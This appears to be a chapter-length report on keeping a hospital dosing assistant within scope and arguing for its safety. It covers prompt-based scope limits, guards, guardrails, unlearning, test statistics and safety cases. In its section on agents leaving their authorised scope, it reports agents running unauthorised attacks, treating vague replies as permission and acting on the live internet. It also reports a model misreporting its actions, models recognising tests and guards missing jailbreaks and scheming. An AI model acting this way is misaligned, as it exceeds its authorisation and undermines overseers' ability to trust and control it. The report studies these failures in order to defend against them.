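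Cybersecurity is also where world models are most accurate, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs. Dickson accepts that proofs are valuable there. But the agency attributed its decision to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to any failure to model the physical world, so the change doesn't settle the dispute in his favour. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to medical devices, energy and epidemics. For scientific models, she suggests that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness.

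ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*. The agency asks for machine-checked proofs of security properties, with assumptions and expected kinds of attack clearly stated. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

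## Keeping a general-purpose model inside its scope

Engineers can prove the hospital's dose-checking program correct partly because it does only one job. The language model behind it can also draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis or write software, and it keeps those abilities even if the hospital leaves them off the list of permitted uses. Older products rarely raise this problem because they generally can't do tasks so far outside their intended use.

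The usual way to tell a model its scope is a *system prompt*, text that the model receives before each conversation. The nurse's question follows as more text, and the model's reply depends on both. Training makes models more likely to follow the system prompt when the two conflict, but they don't always do so. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to explain the settings of a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, a technically correct answer could still breach regulations or professional norms.

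Developers can instruct the model to stay in scope, have a second model check it, restrict its actions with ordinary software, or remove abilities it doesn't need. Most products combine several of these methods, and each fails in a different way.

### Instructions in the system prompt

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models stay within a job described in a system prompt. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including ones for a bank, medical appointment scheduling and a personnel department. Each prompt stated the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, how to resist manipulation, and what to say in response to an *out-of-scope request*, one outside the permitted uses. It also gave examples of good answers and refusals.

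The researchers then sent each assistant three kinds of question. The first were ordinary questions within its job. The second were 3,351 factual exam questions on subjects such as mathematics, which were plainly out of scope. For the third, they had a language model rewrite the exam questions to look like part of the assistant's job while asking for the same information. They repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi, for a total of more than 220,000 questions per model.

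The overall score combines A, the percentage of permitted questions the model accepts, with R, the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised requests:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

This formula penalises both models that refuse everything and models that answer everything. The table gives English results for 11 of the 26 models. The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

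| Model | Permitted questions accepted (%) | Plain out-of-scope requests refused (%) | Disguised requests refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
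| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

The overall score can hide a serious weakness. Qwen-3 (235B) scores 77.8 because it did well on the other two kinds of request, but it answered 71 per cent of the disguised ones. The best commercial models did much better, but even a small failure rate produces many failures over time. If 5 of the 500 questions that nurses ask each day were out of scope but looked like dose questions, the ward assistant would answer about 87 of them a year at Claude Opus 4.1's failure rate.

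Having a model reason before it answers did not reliably help. Seven Qwen-3 models averaged 55 in English without reasoning and 44 with it. But one model's score rose from 65 to 89 with reasoning, so a hospital would have to test the exact model and settings it planned to use.

One failure also made others more likely. When Llama-3.3 acted as the personnel assistant, it refused 99.6 per cent of plain out-of-scope requests at the start of a conversation, but only 53 per cent after it had answered one disguised request. Mistral (24B) still refused over 99 per cent of plain requests after such a failure, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93 to 29 per cent. The hospital could limit this by starting a new conversation for every question, but nurses would then have to repeat themselves.

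Lei and colleagues tried two simple remedies that add text after the user's question. The first tells the model to refocus on the system prompt before answering. It raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95 and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model from 65 to 92. The second asks the model to restate the question in its shortest form and then respond, which removes some of the disguise. It raised Llama-3.3's score to 77 and GPT-5's from 89 to 92.

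Both remedies can make models refuse permitted questions. With the reminder about the system prompt, Gemma-3 (27B) accepted only 37 per cent of permitted questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller commercial model, accepted 57 per cent. Mistral's acceptance rate in Hindi fell to 19 per cent. Nurses would soon stop using an assistant that refused four in five legitimate questions, even if it stayed in scope.

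These tests probably make the task look easier than it would be on a ward. A mathematics exam question is plainly unrelated to a bank assistant's job, whereas a question about a child's dose differs from a permitted one by a single word. The tests also used only one automatic method to disguise questions. Newer models may score higher, but Lei and colleagues regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because further rewording got out-of-scope answers even from leading commercial models.

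### Guards that learn, and detectors of unfamiliar input

Developers can add a *guard*, a separate component that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Many guards are language models trained on conversations that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Such a guard may do badly on an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike its training data.

This weakness is difficult to measure because commercial guards have already been trained on huge collections of known failures. For their MOOD benchmark, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested whether the guards could recognise those failures (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*).

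The main measure is *recall*, the share of unsafe conversations that a guard flags. A guard could reach 100 per cent recall by flagging every conversation, so the researchers set each guard's threshold to flag only 1 per cent of safe conversations of a familiar kind.

They also added detectors that ask whether a conversation is unfamiliar, without judging whether it is harmful. One uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, in this case one trained on safe conversations. The other looks at the numbers that a model computes internally while processing a conversation. It measures how far these numbers, x, lie from their average for safe conversations, μ, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

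D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where safe conversations vary widely. The researchers added the detectors' scores to the guard's, using the largest weight that did not make the guard worse at catching familiar failures.

| Kind of unsafe conversation | Recall, guard alone (%) | Recall, guard with both detectors (%) |
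|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| *Jailbreaks*, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Writing insecure program code | 0.0 | 0.6 |

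The reported average recall rose from 38.8 to 45.7 per cent with both detectors, and to 44.8 per cent with the Mahalanobis detector alone. But this average includes the familiar failures, according to the published rows. Across only the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, recall rose from about 31 to 39 per cent.

The gain is useful. In one comparison, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and a detector did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger without one. But the misses matter more for a safety claim, and even with both detectors, about 61 per cent of the unfamiliar unsafe conversations got through. The hospital's target for dangerous doses allows a safeguard to miss no more than one in 180. If an unforeseen kind of error produced 18 dangerous answers a year, a guard with 39 per cent recall would let about 11 reach a nurse.

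Even that estimate assumes the hospital's unforeseen error resembles the average of the seven. If it resembled a falsely reported tool result, nearly all 18 would get through. A developer can therefore count such a guard as one layer of protection, but can't use its average recall to promise a limit on unforeseen harm.

Commercial guards would catch more of these failures because they have been trained on many of them. Feng and colleagues tested whether broader training helps with new kinds of failure by training guards on six of the seven kinds and testing them on the remaining one. Some of the improvement came from training on kinds similar to the one tested. The variety of the training data clearly helped with a few kinds, including scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most.

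Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs also raise false alarms. The researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from their guards' training data. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with both detectors flagged 98 per cent. Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut its false alarm rate from 98 to 8 per cent, so developers can fix a false alarm with little data once they know about it. On the ward, the first week of a newly approved drug might trigger many false alarms, and each would send a nurse to the duty pharmacist.

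A detector of unfamiliar text can misjudge whether a request is in scope. It might flag a permitted question because a nurse from another hospital used unusual abbreviations. If the model is limited to adult patients, the detector could easily miss a question about a 16-year-old's dose, which looks like thousands of questions about adults. Ordinary software can catch that question by checking the patient's date of birth.

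### Fixed rules on tools and actions

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how much of an agent's scope symbolic guardrails could enforce. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, for example to cancel a ticket or change a record. A *symbolic guardrail* is ordinary program code that checks each action against a fixed rule. Before the agent cancels a ticket, for instance, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer. If the check fails, the code blocks the cancellation, even if the model has been misled.

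Code can only enforce a rule that somebody has stated precisely. The team reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 61 per cent gave the agent no safety or security rules. Another 24 per cent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Five benchmarks had precise rules for the agent's whole job, and in all five that job was narrow. This supports the case for narrow scopes, although benchmarks reflect what researchers choose to study, which may differ from what companies do.

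The researchers then examined the rules for an airline customer service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for electronic medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 safety and security requirements, or 74 per cent. That included 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Simple checks were enough for 95 per cent of the enforceable requirements.

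The medical figure needs some caution because language models wrote those requirements, some with the help of an automated STPA hazard analysis. No clinician checked whether the list was sensible or complete. The medical case is still the closest of the three to the ward assistant, and it had the smallest share of enforceable rules.

To measure how guardrails affect usefulness, the team ran the agents with and without them. The system prompt contained the full set of rules in both cases.

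| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails (%) | Tasks completed without guardrails (%) | Tasks completed with guardrails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20 | 68 | 70 |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21 | 59 | 72 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23 | 59 | 67 |

Guardrails did not make the agents less useful. The car and medical agents improved by a statistically significant amount, while the airline agents' improvements could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent often does better because it receives a message explaining which rule it broke and can try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly.

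Without guardrails, the medical agent broke a rule in 62 per cent of tasks in which simulated users tried to manipulate it into doing so. On ordinary tasks, it broke rules 39 per cent of the time when it had to compose its own requests to the record system, but 23 per cent of the time when it had eight tools for specific purposes.

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every test. This follows from the design, since the researchers counted violations with the same checks that the guardrails use to block them. The result doesn't cover rules that code can't enforce or that the researchers didn't implement. For the medical agent, they implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. Ten of the other 11 needed specialist knowledge they lacked, such as the proper dosage units for different drugs. A dosing assistant would depend on those ten rules, so the hospital's pharmacists would have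 to write them.

The requirements that code couldn't enforce mostly concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably recognise every way of asking. Engineers could instead block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". This makes the rule enforceable but frustrates a customer who writes "refund me for the delay". Each such change trades some usefulness for certainty, and a specification should record who decided the trade was worthwhile.

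Rules on tools are also less effective for a system that mainly produces text. The ward assistant has no tool for ordering drugs, so it can't order one however a request is worded. But a nurse can act on anything it writes. So the hospital needs its rule that only the checking program may display doses, which turns the most dangerous part of the text into an action that software can control.

### Small guards, each with its own envelope

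A guard may need to understand the situation before it can apply a rule. *Assurance of AI Systems* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses this problem mainly for machines such as automated cars. Like the textbook chapter *Safety*, it advises engineers to rely on machine-learned components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler parts that established methods can check.

The guard also has to be independent of the system it checks. When a car's main software fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard using the same picture of the road will let the car drive on. A guard with its own radar and emergency brakes avoids this, but its crude view of the road may make it brake too often.

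Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the car's operating envelope into smaller ones, which they call *micro-ODDs*, and building a separate guard for each. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway guard could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car. A detector identifies the current conditions and selects the guard. Each guard covers fewer conditions, so engineers can examine it more thoroughly and it should interrupt less often.

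This arrangement moves some of the risk to the detector. If it mistakes a motorway for a traffic jam, it will select a guard not designed for those conditions. The authors think that recognising the conditions is simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that engineers can justify trusting, but this is a design proposal and they report no measurements of it.

The idea may suit the hospital better than a car, because a drug's code identifies which guard to use. One guard could be a small program that checks antibiotic doses against weight and kidney function, and another could check insulin doses against a recent blood sugar reading. The assistant would show no dose for a drug without a guard. Pharmacists could add drugs one at a time as they finished each guard, so the permitted list would match what the guards can handle.

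This works because somebody can list the drugs. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, a difficulty raised by both Khlaaf and Bloomfield and Rushby. A single guard for every use would need to be almost as capable as the model, and would be about as hard to trust. Some researchers argue that certain filters must fail in principle, a claim covered in the later discussion of whether any scope can hold.

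### Removing abilities

Every method described so far leaves the unwanted ability in place and tries to prevent its use. Developers can also try to produce a model that lacks the ability, by keeping the relevant material out of its training data or by *unlearning*, which is further training meant to erase the ability.

Filtering the training data has given more durable results. In 2025 a team including Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The models kept their unrelated abilities. When the team trained them further on such text to restore the missing knowledge, they resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million *tokens* (pieces of words), more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods applied after training. But the models could still use dangerous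 information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model with access to a search engine may recover much of what it lacks.

Unlearning takes much less work because developers can apply it to a finished model, but the knowledge often remains in the model. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that nobody could have guessed from the first group. For facts that the models had learned in their original training, accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of erasing them.

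The difference matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. Nurses can't retrain the ward assistant, so an ability that was only hidden would be harder for them to reach. But the supplier can, and might restore the ability by accident during an update, which is another reason for the hospital to repeat its tests after each one.

Both methods work best when the unwanted knowledge is separate from the useful kind. A dosing assistant doesn't need to know how to make a chemical weapon, but it does need to know how drugs affect the kidneys, and that knowledge also helps with diagnosis, which is outside its scope. Calculating children's doses, also outside its scope, involves the same drugs and much of the same arithmetic as calculating adults' doses. No filter could remove everything useful for diagnosis or children's doses without making the assistant worse at its permitted task.

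Reducing a model's size is no substitute for narrowing its training. The smallest general-purpose models in *OffTopicEval* were among the worst at staying in scope. A Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters refused only 19 per cent of plain out-of-scope requests and 1 per cent of disguised ones. Those models had broad training, so the result doesn't rule out a small model trained only on one hospital's material.

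A model that lacks an ability also won't necessarily decline requests that require it. A model that has never learned about children's doses may still produce a number when a nurse asks for one, and the number is more likely to be wrong. Removing knowledge protects people from users who want to misuse that knowledge, but it can increase the danger to users who trust the answer. The hospital would still need software that reads the patient's age and blocks the request.

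### Agents that leave their authorised scope

People often limit which computer systems an agent may touch. In 2026 several tests measured whether capable agents obey such limits when the limits get in the way of their goal. Most of these tests involved cybersecurity, where companies hire testers to attack their systems and state in a contract which machines are in scope. A tester who attacks anything else may be committing a crime.

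*ScopeBench* (2026) ran agents through such scenarios, first with no stated scope, to measure their ability, and then with one. When the only path to the goal lay outside the boundary, agents crossed it in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Models of very similar ability differed widely in how often they stayed in scope, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model is more or less likely to do so. The benchmark also found 331 violations that an evaluator who examined only successful runs would have missed, because they occurred in runs where the agent never submitted the solution.

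The UK's AI Security Institute published a test of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests.

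AISI ran the tests before the model's release, with no live systems involved. It had switched off OpenAI's cyber *classifiers*, which are trained to block this kind of activity, so the figures describe the model without one of its main safeguards and don't estimate how often the released product would do the same. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation, but thinks the model might attempt such behaviour elsewhere.

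Clearer instructions only partly helped. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside the list. It often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In other runs, Eastern Eye reports, the model reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless. A clearer boundary would not have prevented those cases, because the model had already correctly identified the action as out of scope.

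In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra took fewer unauthorised or destructive actions than its predecessor in web browsing and office work. These results and the earlier, contrary ones can both be correct, since the tasks differed. Together they suggest that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also concedes that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

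Agents have also taken unauthorised actions outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, neither in a configuration that customers could buy.

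The instructions for that test were incomplete. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. OpenAI also says AISI had enabled internet access so the agents could download tools, but nobody had told them how they could and couldn't use it. AISI identifies this as a possible contributing cause. A full specification would have had an entry for internet access under tools and permissions, and the safer entry would have limited the connection itself to approved download sites.

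On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, and it was less reliable than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. Unreliable reporting makes acting without permission more dangerous, because people often learn from an agent's own report whether it stayed in scope.

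The company's explanation suggests that the problem won't disappear as models improve. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to abandon difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits. An agent pursuing a goal can treat a scope limit as one more obstacle. The press accounts give no failure rates, so we can't tell how far the model fell short, but the decision shows that a developer can make staying in scope a condition of release.

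By December, AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network that AISI had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. The model gained control in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended.

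That test measured ability, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra keeps to an authorised scope better than the shelved model did. The result still matters for software barriers, because a barrier that blocks a careless agent may not stop one that can find a flaw in it. AISI has warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. An organisation that relies on such barriers would need to test them against each new model before connecting that model.

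## Evidence and argument: showing that the specification is met

The hospital has promised that the ward assistant will display at most one dangerous dose in ten years. Before nurses start using it, someone has to give patients a reason to believe this. A mathematical proof can cover the program that checks doses. For most of the rest of the assistant, the obvious evidence is a long run of tests without a failure, but fairly simple arithmetic shows that such a run can establish only a limited amount.

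### The arithmetic of clean tests

Suppose pharmacists check *n* of the assistant's answers and find none that is dangerous. Assume that every answer has the same probability *p* of being dangerous, and that one answer has no bearing on the next. The probability of a clean run is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would have produced a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

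(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, often called the *rule of three*.

If use of the assistant has grown from 500 to 2,000 answers a day, the hospital would need 150 days of traffic to show that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, because that takes about 300,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them. Nurses will receive 730,000 answers a year, so a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about seven dangerous ones a year. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the trial can't rule out seven.

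One dangerous answer during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the pharmacists would need about 474,000 answers to reach the same conclusion. If the engineers retrain the model in response, the earlier answers came from a system the hospital no longer uses, and strictly speaking the count restarts at zero.

The hospital's actual promise is far stricter than one in 100,000. Over ten years the assistant will give 7.3 million answers, so the pharmacists would need about 22 million clean ones, which is 30 years of traffic. A busier hospital would collect answers faster but would also need a lower failure rate per answer, so it would still wait 30 years.

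Engineers can avoid the wait by generating questions automatically. At ten a second, 22 million questions would take about 25 days. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer is dangerous, which would take one pharmacist more than 200 years of work at a minute per answer. A program could check the answers against the drug list, but it would miss every error in the list.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

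*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers this problem for flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software failing at that rate would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before its first failure. An engineer running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

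Such a strict target is reasonable because airlines fly many aircraft for many years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has several critical systems, which adds to the risk.

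Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

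They also put the limit in a form that managers may find easier to use than an upper bound. For an observer who starts with no information about a system and sees it run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 150 days without a failure, the ward assistant has an even chance of running for another 150 days without one. Its chance of running for another ten years without a failure is 150 ÷ 3,800, or about 4 per cent.

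An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. In one of their examples, an engineer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, she has to hold nearly the same belief before the test. A supplier's good record is a weak basis for that belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, their formula still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next project will fail.

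The same question arises for driverless cars, where the evidence is measured in miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

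Test driving works much better for common harms. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. A hospital trial should also reveal whether the assistant often misreads a table. The trial is least informative about rare fatal errors, and becomes even less so as the assistant improves.

These results have not always reached other fields. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of the 1993 papers. Another contributor defended this kind of best-case calculation because people still claim great safety on far too little evidence, but he considered it unrealistic to ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence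 in its safety before it is driven, and his group prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

### Where AI models break the assumptions

The rule of three is optimistic even for ordinary software, because it assumes that future inputs will resemble the tests, that they arrive at random, and that each test adds new information. All three assumptions are harder to justify for language models.

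A trial that runs from March to July includes no winter flu and few of the nurses who join in September. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, so test cases have to match real use statistically. They also note that engineers had no way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and restored limited access. That was a sensible response, but the new evaluations cover only the failures that staff happened to encounter.

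Attackers cause a different problem because they look for inputs that make the safeguard fail, whereas a failure rate is an average over inputs that nobody chose for that purpose. If one wording in a million gets past a safeguard, a trial of 300,000 random questions has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and share it with others, so the measured rate has almost no bearing on how much harm follows. This matters less on the ward, where every user is a known employee, than for a public chatbot.

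Test results also tend to cluster. If the 300,000 answers concern only 3,000 patients, with 100 questions about each, then a hundred questions may all depend on the same weight and the same kidney test. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With *m* questions per patient and a correlation of ρ between them, *n* answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For a correlation of 0.1, the trial is worth about 27,500 answers. The upper bound rises from one dangerous answer in 100,000 to about eleven, and from seven a year to about 80. Automatically generated questions can be worse, because a program may produce thousands of variations on a few dozen templates.

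Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion, but Butler and Finelli could find no way to justify assuming independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely.

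Testing whether versions of a program fail independently takes as long as testing for the failures themselves. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. A hospital that uses one language model to check another faces the same risk, and it is probably worse there because the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

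### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in tests than in actual use, because its reply depends on the whole text it receives and tests often contain signs that they are tests. For instance, the scenario may be unusually tidy, or the company in it may have an implausible name. If the model is more careful when it detects these signs, a series of tests without failures puts an upper bound on its failure rate in tests, but not in actual use.

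In 2025 a team led by Joe Needham collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from published tests and others from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models and people both did better with records of agents carrying out tasks than with ordinary chats. Developers have since released much more capable models, so 0.83 is probably out of date.

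In a separate 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Such a change doesn't require an intent to deceive, since training may have rewarded caution on questions that resemble exams.

The hospital has a good remedy because its product is narrow. It can run the kind of silent trial it planned for new versions of the model, in which nurses' real questions go to the model but its answers go only to pharmacists. The inputs can't look artificial because they are real. This is much harder for an agent that acts on computer networks, since a realistic trial would let it take real actions. Its developers have to simulate its environment, and the model may notice the simulation, as AISI warned about GPT-6 Astra.

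### How a safety case works

If no single kind of evidence can support the hospital's promise, the hospital has to combine several kinds and explain how they fit together. Engineers do this in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

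The document begins with the scope, including the version of the system, its users and its setting. It then states a main claim about safety within that scope, with an argument for why that claim would be true if several narrower claims were true. Each narrower claim either rests on evidence or is divided again. The scope matters throughout because evidence from one hospital's adult wards is weak support for a claim about a children's ward.

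Writing out the argument exposes assumptions that a test report leaves unstated. If pharmacists check 300,000 answers and find none dangerous, a manager may conclude that fewer than one answer in 100,000 will be dangerous next year. That conclusion also assumes that next year's questions will resemble this year's, that the supplier will not change the model, and that the pharmacists can recognise a dangerous answer. In a safety case, each of these assumptions is a claim that needs its own evidence.

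Reviewers record their reasons for doubt as *defeaters*, a practice that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A defeater may contradict a claim, as when a nurse reports a dangerous dose that the case had ruled out. It may also cast doubt on the step from evidence to claim. If the pharmacists checked only questions that nurses asked during the day, their results may be correct but don't support any conclusion about nights. The case's authors must answer each defeater with new evidence, change the system, or accept the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. They keep the answered defeaters in the document so that reviewers can reopen them when something changes.

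### A case for the ward assistant

The hospital's limit of one dangerous dose in ten years concerns overdoses. A safety case also has to cover other dangerous mistakes, such as a dose too small to treat an infection. The hospital board might tolerate up to ten of these other mistakes a year. The main claim would then be that the current version of the assistant stays within both limits on this hospital's adult wards. An outline of the case might look like this.

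| Claim | Main evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives doses only inside its operating envelope | Tests of the login, age and permission checks | Nobody may have recorded a pregnancy |
| The hazard analysis covers the ways a displayed dose can harm a patient | An STPA diagram that nurses, pharmacists and patients have reviewed | No method can prove that the list is complete |
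| No displayed dose exceeds the listed maximum for the recorded weight and kidney test | A machine-checked proof | The proof assumes that the computer works correctly |
| The records and drug list are accurate enough that a dose below this maximum is not an overdose | Audits of patients' weights; two pharmacists check each change to the list | A wrong but plausible weight leaves no trace |
| Other dangerous mistakes occur no more than ten times a year | 300,000 clean answers from a silent trial | Questions may change, and answers about one patient are not independent |
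| Patients stay protected when the assistant gives no dose and after anyone changes the system | Timed calls to the duty pharmacist; repeat tests after each change | The hospital may cut night cover |

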